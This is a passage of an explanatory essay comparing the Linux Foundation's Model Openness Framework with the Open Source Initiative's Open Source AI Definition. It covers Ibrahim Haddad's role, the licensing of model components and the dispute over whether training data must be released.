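# Ibrahim Haddad, the Model Openness Framework and the Open Source AI Definition

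## What an AI model release contains, and how the two projects began

The Model Openness Framework (MOF) and the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) are two standards, both from 2024, for judging whether an AI model is open. The MOF comes from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other shared software projects, and it sorts models into three classes. The OSAID comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source software, and a model either meets it or doesn't. Ibrahim Haddad, a computer scientist who ran the Linux Foundation's AI work at the time, co-wrote the MOF paper and has described the two efforts as compatible. Whether they are depends on what each standard requires a developer to release, especially whether that includes the training data.

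### What "open source" settles for software

A programmer writes source code, which is text that other programmers can read. A compiler turns that text into instructions for the machine. Someone with only the compiled program can run it, but finding out how it works is hard, and changing it is harder.

The OSI's Open Source Definition therefore requires source code, which must be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", as quoted in the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. It also sets conditions for the licence, which gives people the right to reuse published code. According to the OSI's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, an open source licence may not discriminate against any person or group, or keep anyone from using the program in a particular field of endeavour. A licence that bars commercial use or weapons research fails this test, whatever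 the motive.

The Open Source Initiative reviews licences in an open community process and publishes details of those it approves, including the well-known MIT and Apache 2.0 licences. Because these licences are familiar, a company that finds Apache 2.0 on a package already knows what it may do with the package.

The Open Source AI Definition draws on an older idea, the four freedoms of the Free Software Foundation. They are, as Belshaw quotes them in *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?*, the freedoms to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute modified versions. The second and fourth require access to the source code. The Open Source Initiative restates the four for AI as the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system, for any purpose and without asking permission.

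For software, source code plus an approved licence delivers all four, and a release either is open source or is not. According to *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), the whole release is not open source if even one essential component lacks an open source licence.

### Why a model is harder

Developers write a language model's architecture, which fixes how its calculations fit together. They then run a training program that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the outputs improve, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. The architecture and parameters together determine what the model produces from a given input.

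When the Open Source Initiative (OSI) took up the question of which of these files is the source code, "nobody had a clear answer", according to its FAQ page. Parameters resemble a compiled program in that no human can read them and a machine produced them out of something else. On that view, the source is whatever went into training, including the data. Belshaw reasons in this direction and concludes that without the training data, people are not free to study and change a model. But people who modify models usually start from the parameters and adjust them by further training on new examples, which is known as fine-tuning, whereas hardly anyone modifies a compiled program directly. The OSI relies on this difference when it denies that training data is the equivalent of source code.

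Software licences are also a poor fit for model parameters. White and colleagues point out that parameters are data, while most permissive software licences do not refer to data directly. They call this an untested legal grey area, and imagine a developer who waits until a model has spread widely and then demands royalties. The OSI takes no position on whether copyright covers parameters, and requires only an explicit assurance that they are free for everyone to use.

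### One release, part by part

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model called Heron and puts some of it online. How much a user can do with Heron depends on which parts the laboratory released.

With only the architecture code, a user can study the design and could train her own Heron from scratch at her own expense, but she cannot use the code to answer questions. Parameters without the architecture are an enormous file of numbers with no instructions for combining them.

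With both of these and inference code (the program that feeds in a prompt and reads out the reply), the user can run Heron on her own machines, fine-tune it and, if the licence permits, pass copies on. The laboratory cannot take it back. If the laboratory had kept the parameters, she could only send requests to its servers, and it could change or switch off the model at any time.

Suppose a hospital adopts Heron and finds that it gets the dose of a children's medicine wrong. The hospital's engineers can fine-tune the model on correct examples with their own tools, even without the training code. But they cannot explain the error without that code, because they cannot see which settings the laboratory chose or how it adjusted Heron's answers after the first round of training, and they cannot repeat the process with one thing changed. According to the OSI's FAQ page, another reason to want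 training code is that it is not standardised. Open source software never had to come with an open compiler, because compilers are standardised and a programmer can use another one.

Checkpoints would also help. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters, and a laboratory normally makes many of them during training. If it publishes only the final one, the engineers cannot look back to see when the error first appeared. In its article on open weights, the Open Source Initiative similarly says that without training code or intermediate checkpoints, auditors have trouble finding when and where bias entered a model.

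Only the training data can show whether Heron picked up the wrong dose from a faulty web page. The data would also show whether Heron had already seen the questions of the medical exam on which the laboratory reports a good score. To remove the faulty page and train again, the engineers would need the data, the code that cleaned and filtered it, the training code, and far more computing power than a hospital has. Even then, they would probably not get the same Heron back. The OSI notes that training is hard to replicate reliably, even for the people who did it the first time.

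The rest of the release is documentation: a technical report, the evaluation results, a model card describing intended uses and known risks, and a data card summarising the dataset. Without these, a user can run the model but has little idea of where it is safe to rely on it. Engineers can also learn something from a good data card about data they cannot see, and much of the later dispute between the OSI and its critics concerns how far such a description can substitute for the data itself.

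Few releases come near the full set. White and colleagues reported in 2024 that most developers released only the architecture and the final parameters.

### Open weights and openwashing

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds or restricts. When a developer calls such a model "open source", critics call it openwashing, which means presenting something as open when its licence or missing parts mean that it isn't.

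A release can fall short on either count alone. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration, came out of one of the early grassroots efforts at open development, yet White and colleagues class it as "source-available", meaning that the material is available but under a restrictive licence. They count GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, as open because it is released under the Apache 2.0 licence. They also cite a count in which about 65 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence at all, which leaves users without clear permission to do anything with them.

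Kimi K3 is a current example of a model with a restricted licence. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled it on 17 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights within days, which would let other organisations host and modify the model, as Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). The licence allows downloading, modification, fine-tuning and commercial use. However, a company that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together take in more than 20 million dollars over any twelve consecutive months, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Purely internal use is exempt.

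The threshold counts a company's whole revenue, whatever share comes from Kimi. Huxiu points out that a start-up earning 19 million dollars a year, all from selling model access, owes Moonshot nothing, while a cloud giant that began offering K3 yesterday may need a contract at once. Most users will never notice the clause, but the licence fails the Open Source Definition because it restricts hosting models for customers, which is a field of endeavour. Huxiu's headline nevertheless says that "open source models" no longer want everyone to use them free of charge, which shows how loosely people use the label even when reporting a restriction. Among other Chinese developers, DeepSeek kept its V4-Pro under the MIT licence, and Alibaba put a revenue threshold on its largest Qwen3.8 model while leaving a smaller one under Apache 2.0. An MIT licence settles only the legal question, and a developer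 who uses one can still withhold training code or data.

### Haddad and his five problems

According to Batakji's *Alumnus Ibrahim Haddad on Open Source, Inquiring Minds and the Jobs of the Future*, a lecturer at the Lebanese American University brought a shoebox of floppy disks to class in 1992. They contained Linux, then a very new operating system, and Haddad took the box home. He later earned a doctorate at Concordia University in Montréal and had a long career in industry. OpenForum Europe's speaker biography, *Dr. Ibrahim Haddad*, lists posts at Ericsson Research, Open Source Development Labs, Motorola, Palm, Hewlett-Packard and Samsung, and credits him with founding and directing open source offices at several organisations.

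He became vice president for strategic programmes in AI at the Linux Foundation. By July 2023, according to UXL Foundation's *Dr. Ibrahim Haddad AI 2023* (2023), he was leading two of the Linux Foundation's subsidiary foundations: the PyTorch Foundation, home of a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, and LF AI & Data, which looks after open source AI and data projects. LF AI & Data hosted 68 projects in July 2024. Its Generative AI Commons, a group of more than 200 people from over 80 organisations, developed the MOF.

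In his earlier writing, Haddad treats open source AI chiefly as a matter of software. The Linux Foundation's *AI is better with open source* (2022) summarises a paper he wrote for its research arm, in which he identified over 300 critical open source projects with more than 500 million lines of code. He observed that developers and companies prefer OSI-approved licences because they already know them. He also expected open data licences, such as the Linux Foundation's Community Data License Agreement, to make training data cheaper and help smaller firms compete, though he thought proprietary datasets would continue to exist alongside open ones.

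Two years later Haddad had turned to the models. The Linux Foundation held its AI_dev conference in Paris on 19 and 20 June 2024, and he opened it by listing five problems, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Highlights from AI_dev Paris*. First, people in AI have no common understanding of openness. Second, people habitually put software licences on things that are not software, such as datasets and parameters. Third, models come with a variety of restrictions, including acceptable use policies, which list things a user may not do with a model. Fourth, many developers do not understand what a licence implies for a model. White and colleagues describe people fine-tuning a model that has a restrictive licence and then releasing the result under Apache 2.0, which they have no legal right to do. Fifth, components are released incompletely, which hampers transparency and reproducibility,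 as LF AI & Data explained the following week.

Three of the five items concern licences. The list covers training data only under incomplete release, along with everything else a developer might withhold. In the OSI's process, by contrast, data had been the main point of contention for months.

Haddad has since moved to the car industry. The speaker list for OpenForum Europe's *EU Open Source Policy Summit 2026*, held in Brussels on 30 January, gives his position as Head of Infotainment at Volvo Cars.

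### From 2022 to version 1.0

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) started first, launching Deep Dive: AI, a series of podcasts and panel discussions, in July 2022. The OSI lists Haddad among the speakers on its panel of 20 October 2022. According to the OSI, the main lesson of that phase was that existing software licensing could not cover everything in an AI system.

Early in 2023 the OSI proposed to its partners a drafting process that would end in 2025. The partners thought this was too slow, because companies were already misusing the term "open source AI" and European regulators might write their own definition in the meantime. The OSI's board set October 2024 as the deadline. Participants at workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa drafted the AI version of the four freedoms in the autumn of 2023.

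The two projects became linked in February 2024, when OSI working groups voted on which parts of a system must be open, using a list of parts from a pre-release version of the MOF. Some people worked on both projects, including Cailean Osborne of the University of Oxford, who was second author of the MOF paper and a member of one of those groups. The paper appeared in March 2024, with Matt White of the Linux Foundation as lead author and Haddad as one of six co-authors. In June, at the Paris conference, LF AI & Data released a beta version of the Model Openness Tool (MOT), a website that applies the framework to particular models.

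The Open Source Initiative (2024) announced version 1.0 of the OSAID at a conference in Raleigh on 28 October 2024. Stefano Maffulli, the executive director who had led the work, described the process as difficult, with "the occasional heated exchange", and called the text a starting point.

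## How the Model Openness Framework classifies a model

A laboratory that calls its model "open" may mean that the licence is permissive, that the files are on a public website, or that the material is thorough enough to be useful, and a reader cannot tell which. White and colleagues therefore use "openness" only for what the licences allow. They use "completeness", a word borrowed from the open science movement, for the availability of the components that go into developing a model. Heron would be complete but not open if the laboratory published every component under a licence that bars commercial use. Releasing only the architecture and parameters, under a permissive licence, would make it open but far from complete.

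### Openness is yes or no, completeness comes in grades

People often describe the MOF as a scale of openness. In *MOT*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, Brockmeier (2026) calls Class III the least open of the three classes and Class I the most open. LF AI & Data, a sponsor of the framework, has encouraged this interpretation by advertising "three progressively broader classes of model openness", and White and colleagues refer in passing to "increasing degrees of openness".

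In section 4.3 of their paper, however, they say that the classes measure how complete an open release is and are not a gradient of openness. Each component's licence is either open or not, as with software. Arnaud Le Hors of IBM, a co-author of the paper, still held this view two years later. In *MOT*, the slides for a conference talk in May 2026, he calls openness a "binary property" of a component (Le Hors, 2026).

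On this view, a Class III model comes with fewer parts than a Class I model, but its licences are no more restrictive. Extra parts cannot make up for a restrictive licence on an essential one. A laboratory that published its training logs and every checkpoint would still get no class if it barred commercial use of the parameters.

White and colleagues revised the paper several times during 2024. They added the Model Openness Tool in version 5 and reached version 6 on 18 October. In December, LF AI & Data published the rules separately, without most of the paper's argument, as *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024).

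### The seventeen components

Each class includes everything in the class below it, so the table lists only what each one adds.

| Class | Components it adds | What users can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture; final parameters; technical report or research paper; evaluation results; model card; data card; sample outputs (optional) | Use, modify and redistribute the model; build a product on it; fine-tune it |
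| II, Open Tooling | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools | Understand how training worked; check benchmark claims; make the model run more efficiently |
| I, Open Science | Research paper; datasets; data preprocessing code; intermediate parameters; model metadata (optional) | Audit the whole process; reproduce a similar model; explore the data |

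Class III is meant to be enough for someone who wants to build on a model. White and colleagues concede that it is not enough to confirm all of a developer's claims. For that, an outsider needs the evaluation code and data included in Class II to rerun the tests. Class II still leaves out the training data, which they say developers hold back most often. The developer of a Class III or Class II model has to describe the training data in a data card but does not have to release it.

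Some of the requirements are less demanding than the list suggests. A developer can include evaluation results in the technical report, and need only give the name and version of any standard public benchmark it used. However, the developer must release any optimiser state along with the final parameters, which is a more demanding requirement. The optimiser state consists of values the training program keeps internally, and it lets someone else resume training where the developer stopped.

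The MOT has 16 components and the table has 17, probably because the paper's list of licences puts final and intermediate parameters in a single row. The OSI adopted the component list for its own *Checklist to evaluate machine learning systems*.

### Which licence for which part

LF AI & Data defines an open licence as one that grants the four freedoms for any purpose. It sorts the components into code, data and documentation. Code must have an OSI-approved licence, such as Apache 2.0. LF AI & Data prefers the Linux Foundation's CDLA-Permissive-2.0 for data and, for documentation, the Creative Commons licence CC-BY-4.0, which requires only attribution.

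The Model Openness Framework classifies model parameters as data because software licences suit them poorly. White and colleagues add that data licences deal better with privacy and data rights, and they advise developers to save the architecture and the parameters in separate files, each with its own licence.

The specification requires parameters to have an open licence but only recommends an open data licence. It follows the usual convention of technical standards, in which "must" marks a condition and "should" a recommendation. LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool*, the guide to the software, explains that a component with an open licence of the wrong type passes with a warning. It is a little odd that White and colleagues accept licences such as Apache 2.0 for parameters, since they write that parameters "are not compatible with" them. But a strict rule would have excluded a large share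 of permissively licensed models, including GPT-J, their own example of an open model.

The advice was also hard to follow. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) reports that academic researchers who wanted to adopt the MOF found it complicated to work out which licence text belonged in which part of a release, and asked for one licence that would cover everything. Michael Dolan, the Linux Foundation's head of legal programmes, was writing to the OSI about a licence called OpenMDW, the foundation's response to this request.

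The Linux Foundation released the OpenMDW licence in 2025. It covers a model's architecture and parameters, along with any accompanying data, documentation and software, and lets people deal in all of it "without restriction" under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. A developer who uses it doesn't have to decide whether parameters are software or data, because the permission is the same whichever of these laws applies. Anyone who passes the material on must keep the licence text and the notices of origin. The licence puts no conditions on the model's outputs.

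By the end of August 2026, 12 publishers had released 48 groups of models under the OpenMDW licence, according to *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a blog post on the licence's website. The chip maker NVIDIA released 30 of the 48, so the licence's spread still depends heavily on one company.

OpenMDW helps with openness but not completeness. The Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* explains that the licence applies to whatever a developer chooses to include and does not require any particular part. A laboratory can therefore release parameters alone under OpenMDW and still not qualify for Class III.

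OpenMDW was meant to serve the MOF, but it did not have the OSI approval that the MOF specification requires for code licences when Dolan submitted version 1.1 on 13 August 2026. One clause has drawn an objection. Users lose all rights under the licence if they sue anyone claiming that the model materials infringe a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first. In the OSI's review, Richard Fontana gave the example of a programmer who believes that a model's output copies her code. If she sues, she may lose her licence to the model and to the code released with it. Fontana did not say that this should prevent approval, but he could think of no OSI-approved licence that works this way.

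### Aquila-VL-2B, step by step

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) makes Aquila-VL-2B, a small model that takes images and text. LF AI & Data announced it as the first model to reach Class I.

The developer first makes an inventory of every file, document and dataset that went into the model, with the location, version and licence of each. BAAI's inventory includes the parameters, the training code, a technical report, checkpoints from several stages of training, and Infinity-MM, a dataset that BAAI describes as about 40 million pairs of images and text.

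The developer then maps the inventory onto the MOF's components, which is mostly straightforward. A technical report can replace the research paper that Class I requires if it is equally detailed, and the developer then needs no second report.

The next step is to check the licence. The page for BAAI's *Aquila-VL-2B-Intermediate* lists the licence of the intermediate checkpoints as Apache 2.0. This is a software licence, so it is acceptable for model parameters but not preferred.

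A model's class is the highest one for which every required component is present and openly licensed. BAAI (2024) released the Aquila model, the dataset and the report on 25 October 2024, but did not release the intermediate checkpoints until 19 November. Until then, the model could have reached Class II at most, even though its training data was already public.

BAAI itself then has to record the components and licences in a configuration file and declare the model's class. The tool supplies a badge, which BAAI displays on the model's page. Anyone who thinks an entry is wrong can file a dispute, or propose a correction on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the catalogue's entries are ordinary text files.

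Aquila's classification is open to dispute. BAAI built the model on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, and on an existing image model. Infinity-MM contains the data BAAI used for its own training, but not the data Alibaba used to train Qwen. White and colleagues define the datasets component as the data for any form of training, including pre-training, and make no exception for data that an earlier developer used. On a strict reading, BAAI would need to supply Qwen's training data too. LF AI & Data evidently read the rule more leniently, so that a developer is responsible only for the data from training it did itself. This is practical, since few developers could otherwise build on someone else's model and reach Class I. But a user who wants to trace one of Aquila's errors to its source may be unable to do so without Qwen's training data. The configuration file does have a field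 for the original model, so she can at least see that Aquila was built on Qwen.

### Where BLOOM drops out

BLOOM fails the licence check because its licence, OpenRAIL, is restrictive. Every class requires openly licensed parameters, so BLOOM doesn't qualify for any class, regardless of what else BigScience published.

Graded schemes give very different results. White and colleagues note that an earlier "gradient" approach counted both BLOOM and GPT-J as open. The European Open Source AI Index, updated in August 2026, lists BLOOMZ, a model based on BLOOM, third among its text models, ahead of OLMo from the American institute Ai2. Licensing is one of about a dozen criteria in the index, so good documentation and published data can make up for a restrictive licence.

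The rule is less clear when the lower classes do not need the restricted component. Suppose Heron's laboratory releases all the Class III components under open licences and adds its training code for non-commercial use only. According to White and colleagues' list of steps, a model with incompatible licences "cannot be classified". But they also give instructions to leave such a component out of the configuration file, which would make Heron an ordinary Class III model. The second reading is probably right. The catalogue's model pages have a heading for components released with invalid licences, which would be of little use if a single invalid licence always disqualified the model.

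### Honesty, missing parts and thin documents

No central authority checks the classes. White and colleagues rely on developers to be honest and on the community to notice when they aren't, and they write that misrepresentation "will only harm the reputation of the model producer". This seems optimistic for a scheme meant to combat openwashing, because a company that already calls a restricted model open source has shown that it will accept that risk.

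The entries make some false claims easier to catch, because they tie general claims of openness to particular files and licences. Anyone can read a licence file, but it is much harder for an outsider to check whether the published dataset is all the data that the laboratory used. Even honest entries can get the licence wrong, and cross found that the listing for OpenSeek-Small, another BAAI model, had at times shown a different licence from the one in the model's own files. LF AI & Data label a picture of Aquila's entry a "certification", although developers assert the class themselves.

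The classes are also all-or-nothing. If Heron's laboratory published its training data and training code but held back the evaluation code, Heron would be in Class III, alongside models whose developers had published no data. White and colleagues considered a calculated index but rejected it because a score, unlike a class, doesn't show a developer what to release next. They accept that a simple classification may miss nuances, and they leave room to change it. The catalogue addresses this problem better, because each model's page shows which components are present. Heron's page would list its training data, but badges are meant for people who don't open the page, and they would miss this.

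Another weakness is that the tool does not measure the quality of components. In his 2026 slides, Le Hors describes completeness as requiring each element to be thorough and usable without further context, but the tool's form records only whether a component is included and which licence it has. A data card of two paragraphs therefore counts for as much as one of forty pages. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a data card describe details such as how the developer collected the data. This weakness matters most in Class III and Class II, where the data card may be nearly all that a user learns about the training data.

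### The exception for datasets

White and colleagues contradict themselves on whether Class I requires openly licensed training data. They list "Any including unlicensed" as the acceptable licence for datasets and repeat this in their description of Class I. They require developers to provide the data, whether it is in the public domain, under copyright or under any form of licence. Yet in the section on limitations they write that the MOF "requires data to be open using an open license".

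The exception for datasets almost certainly applies, since it appears in several places in the paper, including the detailed requirements, and LF AI & Data kept it in the specification two months later. The remark under limitations looks like a mistake, but the confusion has lasted. In slides from May 2026, Le Hors states that every component must have an open licence. According to the guide to the tool, a component with no licence is not open, and the guide doesn't mention an exception for datasets. A developer with unlicensed data could therefore meet the written standard for Class I but get a different result from the tool.

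The exception is reasonable because much training data consists of other people's writing and pictures, and a laboratory that collected them from the web has no right to license them to anyone. OpenMDW does not solve this problem, since it leaves users to clear any rights that third parties hold in the material. If Class I required an open licence for every item, few large language models could qualify. White and colleagues leave questions about the use of copyrighted works to courts and legislators, and encourage developers to train on data they have permission to use.

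Class I is the most complete class, but it does not guarantee openness in the MOF's own sense, because it is the only class with a required component, the dataset, that need not be open. A researcher can inspect the data behind a Class I model and look for the web page that was the source of Heron's wrong dose, but she may have no right to share a corrected copy of the dataset or use it for a commercial model.

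### What the MOF leaves out about safety

White and colleagues exclude AI safety, including bias and fairness, from the framework's scope. They also exclude security, privacy and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults). So a hospital cannot infer from a Class I badge that Heron gets its doses right.

The Model Openness Framework paper also discusses the risks of releasing models. People can use an open model to produce disinformation or illegal content, and its developer can't monitor them or take the model back. The paper cites a systematic review that found the benefits of open models outweigh the drawbacks, but it still calls the balance between the two a critical challenge.

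White and colleagues respond to safety concerns mainly by arguing that openness lets outsiders audit a model. How thoroughly outsiders can do this depends on the model's class. Anyone can run a Class III model and look for harmful answers, but White and colleagues say it lacks materials needed for a proper evaluation, including the training data. Tracing a bias to its origin requires the data and intermediate checkpoints included in Class I. Outsiders who find a fault after release can warn users and help improve the next version, but they can't withdraw the faulty one.

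The framework gives no class to a model whose licence restricts how people may use it, even if the developer added the restriction to limit harm. Brockmeier reports Le Hors's example of a model that people may use for anything except military purposes. BigScience also wanted a restriction on use for BLOOM.

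## The Open Source AI Definition and whether training data must be released

The Open Source AI Definition also rejects restrictions on use, so BLOOM fails both standards. Unlike the MOF, the definition has no lower class for a developer who publishes only part of the work. Most of the argument has been about the training data.

### What version 1.0 requires

The OSAID applies the software definition's test, the preferred form for making modifications, to machine learning. That form consists of the parameters, the code, and what the OSI calls data information.

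The code must be complete, which according to BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) includes the programs that processed and filtered the data, the training code with its settings, the testing code and the inference code. The parameters must have OSI-approved terms. The OSI applies the same conditions to the terms "open source models" and "open source weights". If Heron's laboratory put its parameters online under Apache 2.0 and published nothing else, it could not call even the parameters open source.

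The developer must give enough detail about the training data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This includes describing all the training data, even data the developer cannot share: where it came from, what it covers, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or available from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it.

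The Open Source Initiative's FAQ page divides training data into four kinds.

| Kind | Meaning | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, modify and reshare it | Share it |
| Public | Anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Say where to find it |
| Obtainable | Anyone can get it, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable | The developer cannot share it, for reasons it can explain, such as privacy | Describe it in detail |

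If Heron's laboratory had trained on patient records, it would have to describe them well enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

The FAQ page's rule for open data is stricter than the definition. It counts "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form, while the definition's clause requires only descriptions and lists. A laboratory that owned a dataset outright and kept it private could satisfy the clause and still break the FAQ page's rule. The rule for unshareable data is loosely worded. The word "cannot" suggests that wanting to keep data from competitors is not a good enough reason to withhold it, but the FAQ page doesn't state this.

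It is also unclear how much detail about the training data is enough. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a post about an earlier draft of the definition, says that the language model Falcon would fail whatever its licence, because its developer shared no data information. The FAQ page, however, lists Falcon among the models that would probably pass with a different licence.

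### How the vote left training data out

In early 2024 the OSI asked four working groups which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share an AI system. Each group looked at one system: Meta's Llama 2, BLOOM, EleutherAI's Pythia, or OpenCV, a computer vision library. Members voted on whether each component in the MOF was needed for each of the four freedoms, so one person could give a component up to four votes.

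Mer Joyce, whose firm Do Big Good ran the process for the OSI, compared each component's vote total with the mean total. According to the OSI's *Why Artificial Intelligence needs to be Open Source?*, components with more than twice the mean were "required", those with between 1.5 and 2 times the mean were "likely required", and those with between 1 and 1.5 times the mean were "maybe required".

Suppose five components get 42, 31, 22, 4 and 1 votes. The total is 100, so μ is 20. The component with 42 votes is required, the one with 31 is likely required, and the one with 22 is maybe required. Now add five more components that nobody votes for. μ falls to 10, and the component with 22 votes becomes required, although no votes have changed. The rule measures how popular a component is compared with the rest of the list, not whether users can do without it.

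*Report on working group recommendations*, posted on the Open Source Initiative (OSI) forum, lists training data as "maybe required", along with testing data, usage documentation and the research paper. For the next draft, Joyce set the cutoff for required components just above this group because the votes dropped sharply there. The OSI later called the cutoff arbitrary. It wanted to find out whether clearly closed models such as Llama would qualify as open source if training data were optional.

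In September 2024, weeks before the release, Sam Johnston of the volunteer AI laboratory Kwaai challenged the count in the OSI's *We heard you*, a discussion on the same forum. The OSI had counted 20 votes for training data, but Johnston found 28. Only the Llama 2 group had been able to vote −1, and its negative votes had cancelled positive votes from the other groups. Later posts there show that the OSI conceded the mistake and apologised. The OSI then changed the negative votes to zeros and reported the same result.

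The result holds narrowly on Johnston's figures. His totals for 27 components average 19.6, so "likely required" begins at 29.4, and training data was two votes short. Johnston also pointed out that the OSI requires training, validation and testing code, which got only 25 votes. This comparison is weaker because his list has another 21 votes for the same kinds of code in separate rows.

Of the 28 votes for training data, 15 were for the freedom to study, 6 each for use and modification, and 1 for sharing. The four groups had 32 members, so about half of them thought that people need the training data to study a model. A definition meant to guarantee four freedoms should require whatever any one of them depends on. But Joyce's method added the votes for all four together, so a component that all 32 members considered essential only for study would have received 32 votes, well short of the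 roughly 39 needed for "required".

Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris who had voted to require the data, asked the OSI not to claim that the groups had reached a consensus. Maffulli agreed that they hadn't, and said the vote had produced only a working hypothesis. Zacchiroli thought the decision was political and that the OSI was entitled to make it, and he later endorsed version 1.0.

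To test the hypothesis, volunteers reviewed 13 systems, but most could not finish because they could not find the documentation. Pythia, OLMo, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Maffulli noticed that the developers who released their training and data-processing code also released their datasets. In the trial, the draft excluded the models the OSI wanted to exclude, but apparently no model passed while withholding its data.

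### Whether training data is source code

The simplest argument for requiring the data is, in the words of the security expert Bruce Schneier, that "for a neural network, the training data is the source code" (quoted in FOSS Force's *Will Partnership With Eclipse Help OSI Come to Its Senses*). Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, takes the same view and would apply that definition to both the software and the training data. If they are right, the OSI has approved a definition of open source AI that does not require the release of all the source code.

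Mark Collier of the Open Infrastructure Foundation, who took part in the drafting, says this was his first instinct too. In All Things Open's *The Open Source AI definition*, he argues that the analogy between source code and training data fails because source code gives explicit instructions, while training data influences a model through patterns. Anyone with the source code can also rebuild a program easily, whereas retraining a large model takes enormous resources.

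The think tank Open Future accepts that training data is not equivalent to source code. But in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Open Future's Alek Tarkowski and Paul Keller argue that "open source" can apply to AI only by analogy, and that datasets are the component closest to a source.

The dispute over the word matters less than the test in the Open Source Definition, which is how people prefer to modify a work. That depends on the modification. People can fine-tune Heron starting from its parameters, but they need the training data to retrain it without the faulty web page. Schneier's claim is too strong as a general rule but about right for retraining.

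Schneier also says that the definition allows secret "mechanisms". This is a mistake, since it requires the complete training code.

### Studying and changing a model without its data

The OSI concedes much of the argument about study. In its FAQ, it calls open data the best way to let users study a system. A description of the training data is the developer's own account, and outsiders have little to check it against. Even a good description would probably not mention the page with Heron's wrong dose. In the OSI forum's discussion of draft 0.0.9 of the definition, one participant argued that only repeating the training could confirm that the developer had declared all its data. Few outsiders could afford to do that, but searching a published dataset would cost them much less.

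The OSI's answer is that open source has never required full reproducibility. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation went further in the same discussion, saying that the draft asked for too much. He pointed out that many projects under the MIT and Apache licences do not build without scripts that their authors never published, yet everyone calls them open source. He thought the components of the MOF's Class III were enough, and that detailed lists of datasets would help "copyright trolls" find targets.

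The comparison with software doesn't fully answer the critics. Missing data is a bigger obstacle to understanding than a missing build script, because a programmer can still read the code in an incomplete Apache-licensed project but can't read Heron's parameters in the same way.

The OSI has the stronger case on modification for most users, who can fine-tune the parameters or replace the unshareable data with their own and retrain. Researchers are worse off. Debian developer Mo Zhou, replying to Sam Johnston in *The Missing Third Leg*, gave the example of a scientist who improves a training method and tries it on different data. If the new model does better, she cannot tell whether the method or the data made the difference.

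Johnston's example is Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released under the MIT licence with almost none of its training data. He calls it exactly the kind of model the OSI wants to certify. But he also notes that OpenAI withheld the code that prepared the data. The OSAID requires that code, so Whisper as he describes it does not meet the definition.

### Copyright, privacy and medicine

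The OSI's main objection to a data requirement is legal. A developer may have the right to train on a work without having the right to pass on copies. The European Union's exceptions for text and data mining work this way, as another article on All Things Open explains. Privacy law also restricts sharing medical records. Some training methods do not produce a dataset. In federated learning, for example, several hospitals can train a model together while each keeps its records on its own machines.

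The OSI also argues that a data requirement would penalise honest developers, because those who publish their training data are easier to sue. It believes that proprietary companies trained on much the same questionable material, but this is hard to prove because they don't publish it.

The OSI wants open source AI to exist in medicine, and thinks a definition limited to open data would leave it in a tiny niche. A critic could accept that a model trained on patient records is useful but not open source. Some forum participants proposed that developers publish synthetic data when they could not share the original, but the OSI considered this expensive and untested at scale.

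The medical case is a good argument for an exception, but it does not justify a general rule that developers may withhold their data. A laboratory that trains on patient records and its own freely shareable textbook can withhold the records and still publish the textbook, as the FAQ page would require. If the clause included the same requirement, this part of the dispute would be much smaller.

### What fully open models prove

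Johnston answered the claim that nobody could meet a data requirement by naming models that already did. Ai2 trained OLMo on Dolma, a dataset it published, and the developers of StarCoder2 used a public collection of code called The Stack v2. Some working models would therefore have met a stricter definition, which matters because the OSI's board wanted real examples from the start.

Developers may not have the right to distribute everything in the datasets they release. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a dataset that went offline after a copyright complaint. According to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), sharing the Pile appears to be legal in Japan, is the subject of a lawsuit in the United States, and may or may not be legal in Europe. The OSI saw similar uncertainty over the Dolma dataset. If open source status strictly required the release of training data, Pythia might be open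 source only in Japan, or might have stopped being open source when the Pile went offline. Johnston accepts that a model would lose its open source status if its data became unavailable. That would be awkward for a company with a product built on Pythia, since the model itself would not have changed.

These examples do not support every version of the demand. The software engineer Barker (2024) wants the complete training data "under an open license". Pythia would fail this test even with the Pile online, because the Pile contains works that have no open licence. In *Training data access*, another discussion on the OSI's forum, one participant doubted that anyone could train a strong language model from scratch on freely licensed material alone. Johnston asks only for access to the data, under any licence or none, which is also the MOF's rule for Class I. OLMo would still qualify under his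 version, but it would not help a developer who has no right to distribute the data. Nor are models trained on web pages and public code evidence that a hospital could publish its records.

### Who took which side

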